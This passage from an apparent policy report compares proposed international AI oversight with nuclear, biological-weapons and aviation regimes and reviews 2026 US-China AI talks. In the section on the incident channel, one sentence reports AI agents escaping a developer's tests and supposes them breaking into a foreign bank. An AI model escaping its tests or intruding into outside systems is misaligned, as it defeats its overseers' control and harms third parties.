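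An AI agency with the same arrangement would be weaker. The United States and China could each veto any punishment in the Security Council. The agency would also have less time to catch a violation, because a secret run on 100,000 chips could finish within a month. And it would have to keep lowering the amount of computation it looked for, because the computation needed for a dangerous model keeps falling, whereas the IAEA has for decades treated about 8 kilograms of plutonium as enough for a bomb.

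One way to respond faster would be to build the penalty into the hardware. Koopmanschap and Barten describe proposals for chips that would stop working unless their licence was renewed periodically. An agency could refuse to renew the licence as soon as it found a violation. But whoever controlled the licences could also shut down a rival's economy, so Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any such action.

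### Biological weapons and aviation

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans countries from developing or stockpiling biological weapons, but it has no inspectorate. The Soviet Union helped launch the convention and then secretly expanded its own programme. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, which Soviet officials blamed on contaminated meat. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only after Vladimir Pasechnik, one of its senior scientists, defected to Britain in 1989. His defection gives some support for relying on whistleblowers, but it came 17 years after the convention was signed.

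Negotiators spent much of the 1990s trying to add inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention. The talks collapsed in 2001 when the United States rejected the draft, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would put military and commercial secrets at risk. Both objections apply to AI. Cheating would be hard to detect because a data centre looks the same whatever its chips are training, just as a laboratory that makes vaccines can look much like one that makes weapons.

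International bodies have weaker powers in aviation, but enforcement is often better. In May 2021 the FAA found that Mexico's government was not supervising its airlines to international standards. It downgraded the country's safety rating without needing a vote by any international body. Mexican airlines could keep their existing US flights but could not add new ones, which gave American competitors an advantage. Mexico strengthened its aviation regulator and law, and the FAA restored the rating in September 2023.

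This worked because Mexican airlines badly needed American passengers. The threat of losing market access might have a similar effect on an AI developer in a medium-sized country that wanted to sell to the United States or Europe. It would have much less effect on a Chinese company with a large home market, and none on a military laboratory that sells nothing.

### What the United States and China agreed in 2026

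Any serious agreement would need both the United States and China, whose leaders discussed AI at three meetings in 2026. The first, in Beijing in May, led to no signed commitment on AI, according to *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (Stan, 2026). *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that officials held a first AI dialogue shortly before Xi's visit to Washington in September. Trump nevertheless played down the prospect of guardrails during the visit, saying AI would be a big topic but that he wanted to "leave it exactly where it is" (*Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails*, Political Wire, 2026).

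Two days later, the governments announced a continuing dialogue and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes their statements, which are nearly identical. The White House also said both countries had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", or SI, but China's statement still calls it AI.

They met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI* (2026) reports that they agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety. Trump gave no details and warned at the same talks that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that no major military operation should begin without human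 involvement (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

| | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| September, in writing | A dialogue on the risks and benefits of "SI", meeting again by November; a channel for "SI incidents" | A dialogue on the risks and benefits of "AI", meeting again in November; a channel for "AI incidents" |
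| November | Spoken remarks about guardrails and human involvement in military decisions | A written summary in which Xi calls for cooperation on safety risks and for AI to remain under human control |

China's November summary, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), presents human control as Xi's proposal and doesn't mention guardrails or military decisions. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the military understanding would work. None of these accounts mentions a limit on training or any inspections, so an international body has nothing to verify yet.

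The incident channel could still be useful. Suppose AI agents escaped from an American company's tests, as OpenAI's did in 2026, and broke into a Chinese bank. Washington would want to tell Beijing quickly that this was an accident, not an attack. But according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026), it is unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to disclose. The channel would also work only if both sides answered it. China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023.

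### Whether rivals would accept inspection

Realists, who think governments put their own security first because no higher authority will protect them, doubt that the United States and China would let inspectors into their most important laboratories. They argue that a country that kept its promises would fall behind if the other cheated, and that an inspector might be a spy. Both governments have given realists plenty of evidence. The United States tightened its restrictions on AI chips three days before the Shenzhen meeting. Asia Times (2026) reported that before the September visit, Chinese commentators said Washington wanted talks because it feared losing the AI race, and they expected more American controls to follow.

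The history of nuclear testing partly supports the realists. In 1963 the United States wanted seven inspections a year on Soviet territory to check a ban on all nuclear tests, and the Soviet Union would accept no more than three. They settled for banning tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each side could detect from outside the other's territory. Both kept testing underground. A similar AI agreement might cover only the largest data centres, which satellites can see.

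Supporters of an agreement reply that rivals have cooperated when each feared the other's accidents. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis had brought them close to war. In 1971 they promised to warn each other at once of any accident that might set off a nuclear weapon. Loss of control over AI could give the United States and China a similar shared interest, since a system that escaped in either country could damage the other. Baker and colleagues think a serious AI incident or near miss could make governments cooperate quickly.

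A promise to warn a rival is easy to keep because both sides gain from it and neither gives up a weapon. A country could gain a great deal by cheating on a limit on AI training, so the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles is a better precedent for such a limit than a warning agreement. Under the treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles and let each other's inspectors watch. Rivals can therefore accept intrusive inspections, although missiles are easier to count than training runs and relations between the two countries had improved considerably by then.

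Trade might give China another reason to accept inspections. Baker and colleagues suggest that if the United States could verify how foreign customers used its chips, it could sell to more of them without helping their militaries. China would get better chips, and American companies would earn more revenue. But Bessent said in November that China had ordered few of the H200 chips it was already allowed to buy because it was trying to develop its own. Washington would probably have to offer more advanced chips, which its current policy rules out.
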